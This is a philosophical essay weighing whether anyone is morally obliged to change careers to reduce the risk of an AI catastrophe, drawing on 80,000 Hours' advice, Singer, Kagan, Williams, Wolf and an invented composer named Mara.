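# Does morality require changing careers to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe?

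## What it means to be asked to switch to AI risk work

Since the mid-2010s, career advisers and members of the effective altruism movement have urged people to take up AI risk work, which is paid work meant to lower the chance of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can with their time and money. AI risk work includes safety research, policy, security and support roles. The catastrophes it is meant to prevent include weapons built from engineered viruses, the seizure of power by a small group that controls the strongest AI systems, and the loss of human control over systems that act on their own. Whether anyone has a duty to change careers because of AI depends on how much a person must give up to help others, which philosophers have debated for much longer, and on facts about the jobs and the people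 who might fill them.

### Who asks, and for what

The most prominent adviser is 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit named after the rough number of working hours in a 40-year career. It publishes articles and a podcast, advises people one to one, introduces candidates to hiring managers and runs a job board. When it announced a new book for 2026, it cited thousands of recorded career changes and a survey of effective altruists in which it was the most common way into the movement. Many people therefore encounter the request in a conversation about their own next job.

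80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, though for years it also produced new work on subjects such as nuclear weapons and factory farming. In 2025 it announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that its staff would concentrate on helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could do almost any job a person can do at a computer. It would keep its older material online, but almost stop new research on careers unconnected with AI and set a higher bar for listing jobs in other areas on its job board. Its reason was that most of the very best ways to have an impact through a career now involve AI. Some supporters were unhappy. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted a separate organisation for AI, fearing that people suited to other causes would no longer have a way in. 80,000 Hours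 replied that this risk was real, but that its website had not conveyed the urgency its staff thought was warranted.

*The case for prioritising AI risks*, published by 80,000 Hours in April 2025, addresses its argument to individual readers. It argues that AI may soon bring explosive technological and economic change, which would raise the risks of war, of power being concentrated in a small minority, and of humans losing control altogether. Few people work full time on these dangers, and the next few years may matter most. 80,000 Hours had also listed more than 30 organisations and over 300 vacancies, and it thought a newcomer could often find a post after about 100 hours of reading and conversation.

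Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, updated the advice in *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, which Penguin published in May 2026. In the post that launched the book, *Your most important decision*, he wrote that a person's choice of career matters far more ethically than anything else. He thought people could often have 10 or 100 times the impact they otherwise would. In an interview 80,000 Hours released the same month, he described three ways to respond. A person can move into an AI role now, spend a year or two building useful skills elsewhere, or help from their present job by donating, explaining the issue to others and supporting political action.

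The newest statement, from November 2026, leans towards that last route. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) called a full-time switch "fantastic" but said that most people cannot make one. The rest of the piece covers what they can do instead, beginning with telling friends and colleagues about their worries. Rob Wiblin hosts the organisation's podcast, and the piece went out under its name.

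"Switching" covers changes of very different sizes. An accountant who leaves a retailer for an AI policy institute changes employer but keeps her profession. A doctoral student who drops trade negotiations to study how states might verify a treaty on AI changes his field of study, but probably keeps his department and most of his training. A composer who becomes a policy analyst changes career, which means new skills, new colleagues and a new professional identity. A real move can combine these kinds of change. In the interview, Todd described Jess Whittlestone, a philosophy student at Oxford who was most interested in philosophy of mind. She went into evidence-based policy, then AI ethics, and came to lead the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. An argument could show that the accountant must move but fail to show that the composer must, because the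 composer would have to change so much more.

### Where the advice stops short of a duty

80,000 Hours wrote in April 2025 that, for a reader who can find a suitable role that reduces the risks from AI, taking it is "probably the highest expected impact thing you can do". Expected impact means the good an action might do, weighted by how likely it is to do it. The article adds that not every reader should work on AI. Some lack the flexibility to make a large career change now, some would fit a job on another problem far better, and others are too worried by the uncertainty about how to help or are less convinced that the problem is pressing.

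Those three exceptions are narrower than they look, because none of them plainly covers a reader who accepts the whole case, could make the move, and would rather keep the life she has. Someone with a much better fit elsewhere may do more good there, so her exemption follows from the ranking itself. Another exception is for people who doubt the argument. The exception for a lack of flexibility might cover someone with debts or a sick parent.

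80,000 Hours' *What is social impact?* (2023) explains what the organisation means by doing good, and makes no strong claims about what is morally obligated. Its main belief is that helping more people is better than helping fewer. It advises readers to pursue impact within limits, respecting their own family, personal projects and wellbeing, among other things. If pressed for a claim about what people ought to do, the staff would say that we should help others when we can benefit them a lot without giving up much ourselves. They contrast this with utilitarianism, the theory that people must always do whatever most increases wellbeing, however much they sacrifice, so long as others gain more. The staff's principle covers a change of employer that requires little sacrifice, but not a change of career that requires a great deal.

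Todd took the same position on EconTalk's *Making your 80,000 hours count* (2026). When the economist Russ Roberts asked him why anyone should care about impact, he answered that many people do, and that his organisation exists to help those who already want to make a difference. *Moral obligation and moral opportunity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a similar view. It likens helping with AI safety to picking up a five-dollar note, which is probably a good thing to do but is up to the person who sees it.

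80,000 Hours can sound more demanding than its stated position. Its article *This is your most important decision* says that choosing a career is probably the most important ethical decision of a reader's life, which a reader could easily take as an order. But a decision can matter enormously without any one option being compulsory. The article also acknowledges that differences in impact may not be the only ethically relevant factors, and that everyone has other priorities in life. In his launch post, Todd says that people who need to look after themselves or their immediate family should do that first. One commenter still thought he had addressed the claim too widely, and wanted it limited to middle-class readers without dependants or other pressing obligations.

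William MacAskill, a philosopher who founded 80,000 Hours with Todd, had already separated ranking careers from requiring them. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) asked which career a person has most altruistic reason to choose, meaning what she should do in so far as she wants to be altruistic. He set aside what she is obliged to do and what she has most reason to do once everything counts. He found it plausible that a course of action involving too great a personal sacrifice could not be obligatory. A career that demands such a sacrifice can therefore rank first for the good it does without being obligatory.

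The difference between ranking a career first and having a duty to take it matters because the top-ranked career can change. MacAskill imagined Sophie, a graduate who can work as a doctor for a charity on $50,000 a year, or earn $150,000 in a lucrative job and give away two thirds. He argued that she would do more good by earning and giving, and guessed that a typical graduate could achieve 40 times as much that way as by working for a charity. Todd's view in 2026 is that people should donate to AI work, but that those who can change career to it will have a bigger impact still. The two judgements concern different causes, so they need not conflict. But someone who thought she had a duty to take the top-ranked career could have gone into finance in 2013 and then been obliged to retrain in 2026. Duties do change with the facts, so that alone doesn't refute a duty of this sort, but it does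 make the duty hard to follow, since nobody can change careers each time the estimates change.

### Required, permitted and supererogatory

Beneficence is the duty to help others, as distinct from the duty not to harm them. Hardly anyone denies that we have some duty of this kind, but people disagree about how far it goes. An act is morally required if not doing it would be wrong, and permitted if doing it would not be wrong. An act that is permitted but not required is optional. Some optional acts are supererogatory, which means they are good to do but not required. The usual example is running into a burning house to save a stranger.

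*Prudence-based permitting reasons and compensated altruism* uses two cases to show how the same good deed can be required in one situation and optional in another. If you can save a stranger's life just by pressing a button, you must press it. If you can save the stranger only by sacrificing your arms, you have the same requiring reason to help, meaning a reason that makes an act morally required unless something counters it. But the loss of your arms also gives you a permitting reason, which makes it permissible not to do what you have most requiring reason to do. Helping is therefore optional, though still admirable. The paper then questions whether permitting reasons always come from a personal sacrifice. Its first test case is a choice of career in which the more helpful option would also be better for the person choosing.

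The demandingness objection holds that a moral theory is mistaken if it requires too much of people. It is usually raised against utilitarianism, which sets no upper limit on what a person may have to give. A defender can reply that morality really is that demanding and that our sense of "too much" comes from habit, or can try to show that the theory requires less than it seems to. The objection doesn't apply to 80,000 Hours' advice as stated, because ranking options by how much good they do doesn't require anyone to choose the best one. It is relevant to the stronger claim that a reader who accepts the ranking must act on it.

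### How a career differs from a donation

Philosophers who write about beneficence usually have money in mind, and many of their conclusions don't apply well to work. A donor can give 1% of her income or 50%, and can give more next year, but most jobs can't be divided this way. MacAskill pointed out that money can further almost any cause and is easy to redirect, while someone who has built a career in poverty relief would struggle to move into green technology. Todd replied on EconTalk that a career is a series of next steps, none of them final. He is right about the first step, since a person can go back after a year of training, but after ten years away she may be unable to return to her old profession.

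A charity will also take money from almost anyone, whereas a job requires an employer willing to hire the applicant. Todd admits that many AI jobs are very competitive. Nobody can have a duty to hold a job that no one will give them, so at most a person could have a duty to try to get one, by retraining, applying, and perhaps continuing to apply after being rejected.

A grudging donor's money buys as many malaria nets as a cheerful donor's, but a policy analyst who wishes she were elsewhere will probably write worse briefings and will be thinking about leaving. A job also fills so much of the week and supplies so many of a person's friends that it becomes part of how she sees herself, which few people would say of a regular donation. Todd replies that, in his experience, people who try an unfamiliar field often come to find it absorbing, as Whittlestone did. That is a fair reason to try the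 work before ruling it out, but it gives no assurance to someone who already has a vocation.

People are poor judges of whether a career choice or a donation is the larger sacrifice. Todd told Roberts that when he said he would donate 10% of his income, his mother worried about the hardship. He thought that if he had announced he was becoming a teacher, she would never have remarked on a pay cut that might have come to two thirds. Custom seems to make people overlook income lost through a choice of career more readily than income given away. So people's sense that a demand to switch careers is outrageous, or perfectly normal, is weak evidence of how much they would give up by switching.

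In his launch post, Todd claims that anyone able to earn a graduate salary in a rich country could save 80 lives over a career by giving, without changing jobs. If that is even roughly right, a person's keeping her current job does not amount to refusing to help, and an argument that she must help a great deal does not by itself show that she must do so through her work.

### Mara

An invented case will help test the arguments. Mara is 35, and she composes and teaches music. A fellowship programme offers her a funded year of training in AI policy, one of the paths recommended in 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*. Todd says that such fellowships last three months, a year or sometimes two, so her offer is ordinary. It pays only for the training, and any job afterwards would depend on someone choosing to hire her.

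Suppose that switching would make Mara's life as a whole worse by as much as losing five good years, though she would not die sooner. This loss includes everything, such as the music she would never write and the pupils she would give up, minus whatever she would enjoy in the new work. The number is illustrative, like the other figures attached to her case, and nobody has measured such a loss for a real composer. The loss is set high and stays the same across the arguments, while the good she might do varies.

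Mara's case also assumes that switching would be a sacrifice for her. She would be good enough at policy work to be worth training, but she would miss the music for the rest of her life. Todd thinks that work on serious problems is often better for the person doing it as well as for the world, and he may be right about plenty of people. If he were right about Mara, she would give up little by following the advice, and even the modest principle of 80,000 Hours might imply that she should switch.

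## The argument that a person may be required to switch

The argument for a duty to switch careers developed from an older argument for a duty to give money. By November 1971, war, a cyclone and long-standing poverty had left at least nine million people from East Bengal, now Bangladesh, as destitute refugees. Donors had sent about £65 million of the estimated £464 million needed to keep the refugees alive for a year. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1972) argued that people in rich countries who gave little or nothing were doing something wrong, and that it was a mistake to call a large gift "generous" because they owed it.

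### From money to working time

Singer assumes that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. He then offers two versions of a principle. Under the strong version, we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Under the moderate version, we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. In his example, a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter so little compared with a child's death.

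Neither version makes an exception for distance or for cases where other people could help. Singer thought it absurd that a bystander should have less of a duty to save the child because others around the pond were also doing nothing. On this view, Mara could not excuse herself by saying that thousands of other people could do AI policy work, unless one of them was going to do what she would have done.

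Most of Singer's article concerns money, but his principle covers anything a person could use to prevent harm, and he accepted that this includes time. Critics of utilitarianism had complained that it would require everyone to work constantly for the general happiness. Singer replied that his own principle would not require this if there were nothing terrible to prevent, but that in the world as it is, we ought to be "working full time to relieve great suffering". He allowed for rest, since exhausted people help less. He did not say that everyone must resign and join a relief agency, and someone who earned a high salary and gave most of it away would presumably meet the requirement.

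This argument extends easily to careers, because a job takes up more of most people's time than anything else they could redirect. Suppose Mara could save a stranger's life by giving up one weekend of composing. Singer would say she must, just as she must go without a new coat. Giving up a year of composing, or all of it, would be a much larger sacrifice, but the strong principle lets her stop only when her loss becomes comparable to the harm she would prevent.

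The moderate principle requires much less. Almost anyone would count giving up music for life as a morally significant sacrifice, so it does not oblige Mara to switch, though it might oblige someone who would sacrifice little by switching. In a later postscript, Singer conceded that the moderate version makes the duty to help too easy to escape, and he stood by the strong one. He also rejected the suggestion, which he attributes to the philosopher John Arthur, that we may give our own interests extra weight simply because they are ours. He thought this conflicted with the impartiality that moral judgement involves.

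The argument for requiring Mara to switch therefore depends on the strong principle, and the pond case supports that principle less than it seems to. Muddy clothes are a trivial loss, so a person can agree that we should wade into the pond while accepting only the moderate version. To test the strong version, we would need a case in which the rescuer loses something like a vocation, and people disagree about such cases.

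### Three arguments about careers

MacAskill lists three modern philosophers who argue against the permissibility of a non-altruistic career: Norman Care, Peter Unger and Sarah Buss. (He adds that Karl Marx defended a duty to pursue an altruistic career in one of his first essays.)

Care set out his position in "Career Choice" (1984) and developed it in two later books, which the chemist Jeffrey Kovac summarises in *Moral Rules, Moral Ideals, and Use-Inspired Research* (2007). Care addressed what he called competent individuals, people able both to realise themselves and to contribute to the lives of others. He thought that which of the two should come first in major life decisions depended on the state of the world. If everyone were well enough off to pursue a project of their own, people could put self-realisation first. If some were not, but institutions could reliably relieve their deprivation,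 a mixture would be reasonable. Care thought the actual world met neither description, because much of its population lacked basic necessities, the gap between rich and poor countries was enormous, and the efforts to help were plainly inadequate. He concluded that in such a world competent people must put service ahead of self-realisation when they choose a career, even if this requires great sacrifice.

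Care recognized how much this demands of people. Cholbi (2020), in *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, quotes him as saying that a person "may be, in important part, one's career". Cholbi draws the opposite conclusion to Care's from this fact, which Care takes to show only how large the sacrifice is.

The argument applies to AI fairly easily. Care already counted future generations as members of the moral community, and someone who thinks governments and companies are failing to control a grave danger can substitute that failure for the failure of aid in Care's argument. But destitution already existed when Care wrote, whereas an AI catastrophe is a possibility, so anyone making the new argument also needs a way to weigh a chance of disaster against a loss that is certain.

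Kovac admires the position but says that Care does not completely justify it. Care holds that human beings live in a tightly connected moral community and share one another's fate. Someone could accept this and still doubt that it obliges anyone to make more than a moderate sacrifice. Kovac recommends that scientists treat service as a moral ideal, and on the definition he borrows, a person who falls short of a moral ideal does nothing wrong. His reasons for softening the demand are mostly practical. A scientist who thinks only of service may lose her funding and help nobody, and her training limits which problems she can work on. Like Singer's allowance for rest, these reasons concern how to help effectively. They would not excuse Mara, who has the funding and the aptitude.

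A natural response to Care is that hardly anyone believes it. In *Living High and Letting Die*, Unger (1996) argues that our lenient judgements about people who fail to help come from distracting psychological tendencies, and that by the values we already hold, letting distant people die when we could save them is monstrously wrong. If he is right, the widespread sense that a composer may keep composing is poor evidence that she may. But his explanation of why we excuse people who ignore an appeal for money may not explain why we excuse people who keep a vocation. A donor loses some comforts, while Mara would lose the work she has built her life around, and we may be lenient towards her because we see that loss clearly.

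Buss (2006), in *Needs (Someone Else's), Projects (My Own), and Reasons*, examines attempts to defend people who choose a less helpful career. *Should You Switch to an Altruistic Career?*, a prize essay Benjamin Lange wrote as an Oxford student, illustrates the problem with someone about to finish a doctorate in philosophy. She can take a prestigious research post or a job helping people who are very badly off, and she strongly prefers philosophy. According to Lange, Buss argues that every argument in the literature fails, whether it tries to justify the less helpful career or dismiss the question. Lange finds this convincing and calls the result an impasse.

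Lange then tries to refute this argument. Borrowing from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, he argues that we have reason to keep things we already value even when we could replace them with something better, as a man might keep a fountain pen he has used for 15 years. A career in which someone has invested years of effort and feeling has this kind of value. The defence is limited, as Lange admits. It justifies changing slowly more than never changing, and it offers little to a student who has Mara's talent but has not yet started a career. One reader of the essay raised a harder problem, which is that trying to be a good person may also be one of Mara's long-standing projects, in which case Lange's argument supports both staying and switching.

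### Who owes whom a justification

Buss's argument has force only if a person needs a justification for declining to help. Shelly Kagan (1984), in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, argued that one is needed. He defines consequentialism as the theory that an act is permissible only if no available alternative would have better consequences. Nearly everyone objects that this demands too much, but Kagan complained that most philosophers assume a permission to do less than the best. He wanted an account of what grounds that permission, beyond the intuition that it exists.

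According to ordinary morality, Mara may keep her music, she must save a life when she can do so without sacrificing anything, and giving up her music to help others would be admirable. Finding a ground for the first claim is difficult because someone who accepts all three needs one that does not undermine either of the others.

Kagan tested three recent defences against this standard. David Heyd had proposed that reasons to promote human welfare and reasons to pursue one's own ends cannot be compared in strength, which would explain why a person may act on either. Kagan replied that if they can never be compared, the reason to save a life cannot outweigh even a trivial reason of one's own, and nobody would ever have to help. Thomas Nagel gave the example of someone who badly wants to become a first-rate pianist and so has a reason to practise, though other people have little or no reason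 to care whether she succeeds. Kagan found no adequate explanation of this difference. He added that if the pianist's personal reason outweighs the reason to help others, it is hard to see how she could be right to sacrifice her ambition to help them. Samuel Scheffler defended an agent-centred prerogative, a permission to give one's own life and projects more weight than they have impartially. Kagan thought Scheffler had described this permission without showing why anyone should have it.

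Heyd also claimed that justice forbids making a person work ceaselessly for the welfare of others. Kagan replied that a person may have a duty to make a sacrifice even if society may not impose it on her. No government may conscript Mara into AI policy, and most people would be appalled if one tried, but their reaction does not settle what she ought to do about the fellowship.

Philosophers now have a partial answer to Kagan in the distinction between requiring and permitting reasons. If Mara's loss is a permitting reason, it can make staying permissible without making it wrong to go. Nagel's account could not support both conclusions. The distinction accurately describes the structure of ordinary morality, but it does not explain why a loss to the person choosing should have this effect, which is what Kagan asked.

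He ended by suggesting that the error may lie in our intuition rather than in consequentialism. That is possible, but three inadequate defences do not establish it. Singer's principle also gets much of its appeal from an intuition, the one about a child in a pond. Someone who relies on that intuition can't dismiss the one about the composer merely because nobody has yet explained it.

### Eighty lives, or 100 million

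Under the strong principle, whether Mara must switch depends on how what she would lose compares with what she could prevent. Suppose her switch would reduce by one in 100 million the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone alive. (Whether one career could achieve even that is a separate question.) With about 8 billion people alive, her switch would save 80 lives in expectation (8 billion divided by 100 million).

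This figure includes only people who already exist, and it requires only the assumption that their deaths would be bad. A person can therefore accept it without accepting longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do now.

If each of the 80 people would otherwise have lived another 40 years, Mara's switch would save 3,200 years of life in expectation, and she would lose the equivalent of five. The expected gain would equal her loss if her work lowered the risk by only one in 64 billion. If it lowered the risk by more than that, her sacrifice would not exempt her from switching under a strict application of Singer's strong principle.

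Singer wrote about what it is in our power to prevent, and Mara would almost certainly prevent nothing. In all but one case in 100 million, the catastrophe would happen whether or not she switched, or would never have come. The argument also assumes that a tiny chance of saving everyone is as valuable as saving 80 people for certain. One reason to accept this is that if a million people each lowered the risk by one in 100 million, and their efforts added up, together they would lower it by one percentage point, which is not negligible. It would be odd if that joint effort were valuable and no part of it were. Still, a person who feels bound to rescue a child in front of her may reasonably ask whether she is equally bound to change careers for a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe.

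The other step concerns what Mara would do if she kept teaching music. Todd's figure for the lives a graduate could save by donating is also eighty. If Mara could earn and give that much as a music teacher, a switch of this size would save only as many people alive today as her donations would. If she could both switch and donate, the strong principle would probably require both.

Counting future people makes the stakes much larger. In *Moral demands and the far future*, Andreas Mogensen starts from an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If the Earth remains habitable for another billion years, with at least a billion people alive at any time, the future holds at least a billion billion years of human life, or 10^16 lives of roughly 100 years each. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in 100 million, which is a millionth of one percentage point, would then be worth at least 100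 million lives (10^16 ÷ 10^8).

This second figure depends on humanity never recovering from the catastrophe. If a disaster killed 99% of humanity and the survivors rebuilt, nearly as many of the 8 billion people alive today would die, but most of the 10^16 might still be born. The figure also depends on counting lives that never begin as losses, since nearly all the lives it includes belong to people who will never exist if humanity dies out.

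Under total utilitarianism, an outcome is as good as the sum of everyone's wellbeing in it, so each additional happy life makes the world better and the figure of 100 million stands. Average utilitarianism divides that sum by the number of people. If future people would be about as well off as everyone up to now, their existence would not change the average, and preventing extinction may have no value. A third view, which Mogensen calls the axiological asymmetry, holds that adding a miserable life makes the world worse but adding a happy one makes it neither better nor worse, so the happy lives that survival would bring add no value. Some philosophers also hold that populations of different sizes cannot be compared, so a longer future is neither better nor worse than a shorter one.

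Mogensen nonetheless argues that the far future dominates on the first three views, because there are other ways to affect it. In his example for average utilitarianism, a trillion people live across all of history. An action with a chance of just over one in ten million of making the last 900 billion people 1% better off on average does more for the overall average than curing 1,000 people of an illness that would otherwise leave their lives with no wellbeing. For the asymmetry, he uses infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which kills children after great suffering. At the present American rate of one in 320,000 births, a future of 10^16 people would include more than 30 billion cases.

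These examples support a general claim about the importance of the future, which is not enough to justify taking a particular job. Someone who accepts the asymmetry would have reason to work on preventing vast future suffering, but an AI policy institute may or may not do that work. The claim that Mara's switch is worth 100 million lives because it makes extinction less likely depends on total utilitarianism or something close to it. Mogensen thinks total utilitarianism is the most plausible of the standard theories, though he acknowledges that its implications are hard to accept.

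At that scale, morality could demand much more than a career change. *The Tyranny of Existential Risk* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the result as "the total subjugation of all other values". If the future at stake is large enough, it is difficult to justify spending an hour on anything except protecting it. The post answers the objection that we know too little about the future to influence it by arguing that even slight influence would have enormous expected value. It also considers extending Singer's allowance for rest to friendship and love, on the ground that they keep people productive. That defence weakens as the danger gets nearer, because there is less time to benefit from the added productivity. The author thinks we should go to great lengths to avoid the conclusion. A reader who finds it absurd might reject the strong principle or the view about population,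 though rejecting the view about population would not change the figure of 80 lives.

### The people left unhelped

David Sobel published a reply in 2007 to the objection that a moral theory demands too much, which someone might raise on Mara's behalf. As Mogensen explains it, people who make this demandingness objection count the burdens a theory places on those who must help, but overlook the burdens on those who go without help. A theory that lets the rich spend their money on luxuries places little burden on them, but it leaves a child to die of malaria, which is a far heavier burden than any donor would bear. Mogensen calls the burdens on helpers active demands and the burdens on those who depend on others passive demands. Sobel concludes that utilitarianism looks uniquely harsh only to someone who already thinks that a person's claim not to have to help is stronger than another person's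 claim to be helped. Utilitarians deny this, so the objection assumes what it was meant to prove.

Mogensen accepts that this is a strong argument about poverty but argues that it fails for the far future. Anything we do that significantly alters the long run also alters who is born. Suppose we neglect the future, and people 1,000 years from now live worse lives than others would have lived in their place. Those people have lost nothing through our neglect, because they would not have existed if we had acted differently. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The point is even clearer for extinction, because those of the 10^16 people who are never born cannot bear any burden. Their absence may make the world worse, as total utilitarians believe, but Mara does not leave them to suffer by keeping her job.

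The one exception is future people whose lives may be so bad that they would have been better off never existing. A theory that permits us to let such lives come about does impose something terrible on them. This hardly helps the argument for preventing extinction, because a longer human future would contain more people, and some of them would have such lives through bad luck. Mogensen therefore reckons that saving humanity may itself place heavy burdens on a very large number of people.

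Mogensen also turns Sobel's point against utilitarianism. A utilitarian who thinks the far future matters most would direct money and talent towards it and away from people now living in extreme poverty, who would be worse off as a result. Less demanding theories at least allow us to help them. Mogensen had previously been struck by the reply that other theories are hard on the poor. No longer being able to rely on it inclined him to think utilitarianism less plausible, though he expects others to disagree.

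None of this applies to the 8 billion people alive now. They exist whatever Mara does, and each of them would die in the catastrophe, including the poorest, whom Mogensen worries about. Sobel's reply therefore still holds for the 80 lives, and this smaller figure is the better basis for a complaint against someone who doesn't switch careers.

This complaint is unusual, though, because the loss is divided among so many people. In cases like Sobel's, one child dies because one person doesn't help. If Mara keeps composing, each of 8 billion people runs an extra risk of one in 100 million, which is an expected loss of about 13 seconds for someone with 40 years left to live. Someone who compares people one at a time will think that her five years far outweigh anyone's 13 seconds, while someone who adds the losses together gets 3,200 years. The second person can also point out that if the catastrophe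 came and she could have stopped it, everyone would have lost the rest of their life rather than 13 seconds.

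## The objection from integrity and personal projects

Anyone who compares Mara's five years with everyone else's 13 seconds, or with 3,200 years in total, treats her music as an amount to weigh against other amounts. The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought it was a mistake to treat a project around which someone has built a life this way, however much weight the calculation gives it. He made the argument in "A Critique of Utilitarianism", his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), whose other half is by the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, and developed it in a 1976 essay, "Persons, Character and Morality".

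### Ground projects

Williams thought that crude versions of utilitarianism leave out some of the things people want. Almost everyone wants food and shelter, and most people have tastes they could change without much regret. A commitment is different because the person identifies with it and takes it seriously as what her life is about. Williams thought someone could be committed to a career, as well as to people, causes and institutions. *Against commitment* (Venkatesh 2022) illustrates the difference with opera. Someone who enjoys the tune of an aria has a taste, while an opera lover has a commitment if she studies the history of the form, follows new productions, argues for its value and thinks of all this as part of who she is.

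Williams's 1976 essay introduced the term "ground project" for a commitment that gives a person a reason to go on living. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a book chapter that examines the essay, says that such a project gives meaning to a person's life, propels him into the future and may conflict radically with morality. An ordinary preference doesn't give a person a reason to go on living. Mara may prefer the piano to the organ, assuming she will be alive to play, but composing may be part of why she wants to be alive.

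Williams concluded that impartial morality can require something unreasonable, because a person who gives up his ground project for the good of the world may be giving up whatever made him want to live in that world at all. Few career changes require a sacrifice that large. Williams thought that most people have many connected projects, and that their lives would lose meaning only if they lost all or most of them. Mara would lose the equivalent of five good years but would still have a good deal to live for. The accountant who moves to an AI policy institute may not lose any ground project.

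Ground projects can be altruistic, so preventing an AI catastrophe may be one. Someone who has spent ten years on AI safety could raise the same objection if career advisers began to rank another problem higher and urged her to switch to it.

### Alienation from one's own actions

The 1973 argument covers more people, because it concerns commitments in general. A utilitarian's one overall aim is to bring about the best outcomes. Williams pointed out that this aim would be empty unless people also wanted other things, since nobody becomes happy by pursuing happiness and nothing else. A utilitarian should therefore be glad that Mara is devoted to music.

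The problem arises when she makes her own decisions as a utilitarian, because she must then see her music "as one satisfaction among others, and a dispensable one". Whether she may continue depends on what other people do, including engineers at AI companies, the officials who regulate them and the other applicants for her fellowship. She may go on composing if the companies slow down but must stop if they speed up, even though her music and her reasons for writing it are the same. Williams thought that someone who decides like this becomes a channel between other people's projects and the best available outcome. Her actions no longer come from her own convictions, which is what he meant by saying that utilitarianism attacks a person's integrity.

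Utilitarians will answer that they have already counted what the music means to Mara. Williams expected this reply and denied that giving the music more weight would help. In his view, a person who is willing to treat a central commitment as one more item in the calculation has already conceded the argument. The figure of five good years treats Mara's music in the way he distrusted, because it includes everything she would lose.

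Williams's argument doesn't establish that Mara may keep her career. In one of his cases, a soldier is about to kill twenty prisoners but will free nineteen if a traveller named Jim shoots one. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, but wrong about George, a chemist considering a job in weapons research. He objected that nobody could find the right answer just by asking the utilitarian's questions.

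Venkatesh reads the objection as a claim about attitudes. A committed person doesn't treat dropping her project as one of her options, and if extreme circumstances force her to, she has to think in an unfamiliar and unsettling way. Marshall (2025) likewise argues, in a master's thesis, that Williams's target was alienation from one's own ethical judgements, and that critics misread him when they take him to be objecting that morality demands too much. If Venkatesh and Marshall are right, Mara could refuse to decide about the fellowship by calculation, think hard about what her music means to her, and still conclude that she ought to go.

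Venkatesh thinks people should give up commitment in this sense. A composer relies on instrument makers, on whoever grows her food, and on a society that recognises composing as something a person can do with her life. If she uses these people but refuses in advance even to consider setting her project aside for their sake, she is treating them as tools. A person can object to that without being a utilitarian. The demand is modest, since it requires Mara only to consider the fellowship, not to accept it. The criticism seems fair to anyone who refuses even to consider such a change, but it leaves open how much Mara's music should count once she does consider it.

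Venkatesh also cites Samuel Scheffler, who thinks that if people knew humanity would die out a generation from now, many activities would seem less worthwhile to them and some quite pointless. Composing is plausibly among these activities, because composers write for listeners, including later ones. So Mara's music gives her a reason to want the catastrophe prevented, and this reason does not depend on utilitarianism. But it is a reason to want somebody to do the work, and she could act on it by giving money instead of changing careers.

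### Moral saints

Susan Wolf (1982), in *Moral Saints*, asked whether it would be good to be a moral saint, someone who always does the morally best thing. She was glad that neither she nor the people she cared about most were saints. She thought a saint would have no time to read Victorian novels or play the oboe. She described two types. The Loving Saint is made happy by other people's happiness, and gives up a fishing trip so gladly that Wolf wondered whether he had ever really loved fishing. The Rational Saint has ordinary desires but denies himself out of duty, and she suspected him of self-hatred or a fear of damnation.

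Musicians give up a great deal for music too, so Wolf needed to explain why devotion to morality is worse. She answered that a would-be Olympic swimmer wants to swim more than she wants other things, and chooses to sacrifice them. The desire to be as good as possible, Wolf thought, ranks above a person's other desires and demotes them, rather than competing with them. A utilitarian may take up the oboe if it refreshes her for more useful work, but only while she is willing to stop as soon as it no longer serves the general good. Wolf thought a passion held on that condition would be weak and rather peculiar, and she borrowed Williams's remark that such a person has "one thought too many". The same complaint applies to people who defend friendship because it keeps them productive.

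Wolf thought it absurd to deny that Mother Teresa was morally better than Katharine Hepburn, and she accepted that, in the world as it is, a person adds far more happiness by caring for the sick and starving than by leading a richer life. But we can also judge a life from what she called the point of view of individual perfection, which concerns what kinds of person it is good to be. From that point of view, a gifted composer's life may be as good as a saint's, or better. Mara's reasons for staying in music would then be good reasons in their own right rather than excuses. Wolf had no rule for deciding between this point of view and the moral one when they conflict, and she doubted that anyone could produce one.

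However, a person can work in AI policy without becoming a saint. An analyst can work ordinary hours, play the oboe on Sundays and laugh at the Marx Brothers, whose films Wolf thought a saint could not enjoy in good conscience. Her argument is more convincing against a morality that directs every hour than against one that requires a single change of career. It still has some force for Mara, because she may need more than her Sundays to compose seriously.

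### Career conservatism

Lange uses career conservatism to explain why Mara's own career should count for more with her than a better one she could take up. The view borrows two ideas from Cohen. Something has particular value if it is valuable as the individual thing it is, beyond any qualities a replacement might share. It has personal value if it is valuable because of someone's history with it. Lange holds that careers have both kinds of value, and that a person who swapped hers for any better one that came along would be failing to recognise them.

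Personal value grows with the time and feeling a person invests, so the defence is weaker for people who have invested less. Lange contrasts a philosophy professor who has worked for decades with an undergraduate who has just begun. If Mara has been composing since she was 15, she has 20 years behind her. The doctoral student who might leave trade negotiations for AI treaties has perhaps two or three, and someone choosing a first degree has almost nothing to conserve. Cohen thought we have a reason not to destroy a picture painted five minutes ago for its pigment, even to paint a better one, so a beginner also has some reason to keep a project, but one too small to outweigh much.

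Lange admits that he can't measure this value even for the professor, and argues only that it isn't trivial. If this value is added to the loss to Mara's own life, it would have to be worth more than 600 times her five-year loss to outweigh an expected gain of 3,200 years. Lange could follow Williams in refusing to weigh it, but he begins by assuming that morality leaves some leeway, and Singer's strong principle leaves very little.

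Lange allows for slow change because a person can often add a new project without destroying the old one. Mara might keep her pupils, read about AI policy in the evenings, and see whether her interest grows. A full-time year of training is harder to justify by this reasoning. But if the next few years are decisive, as 80,000 Hours believes they may be, a composer who spends ten years moving into policy could arrive too late to help.

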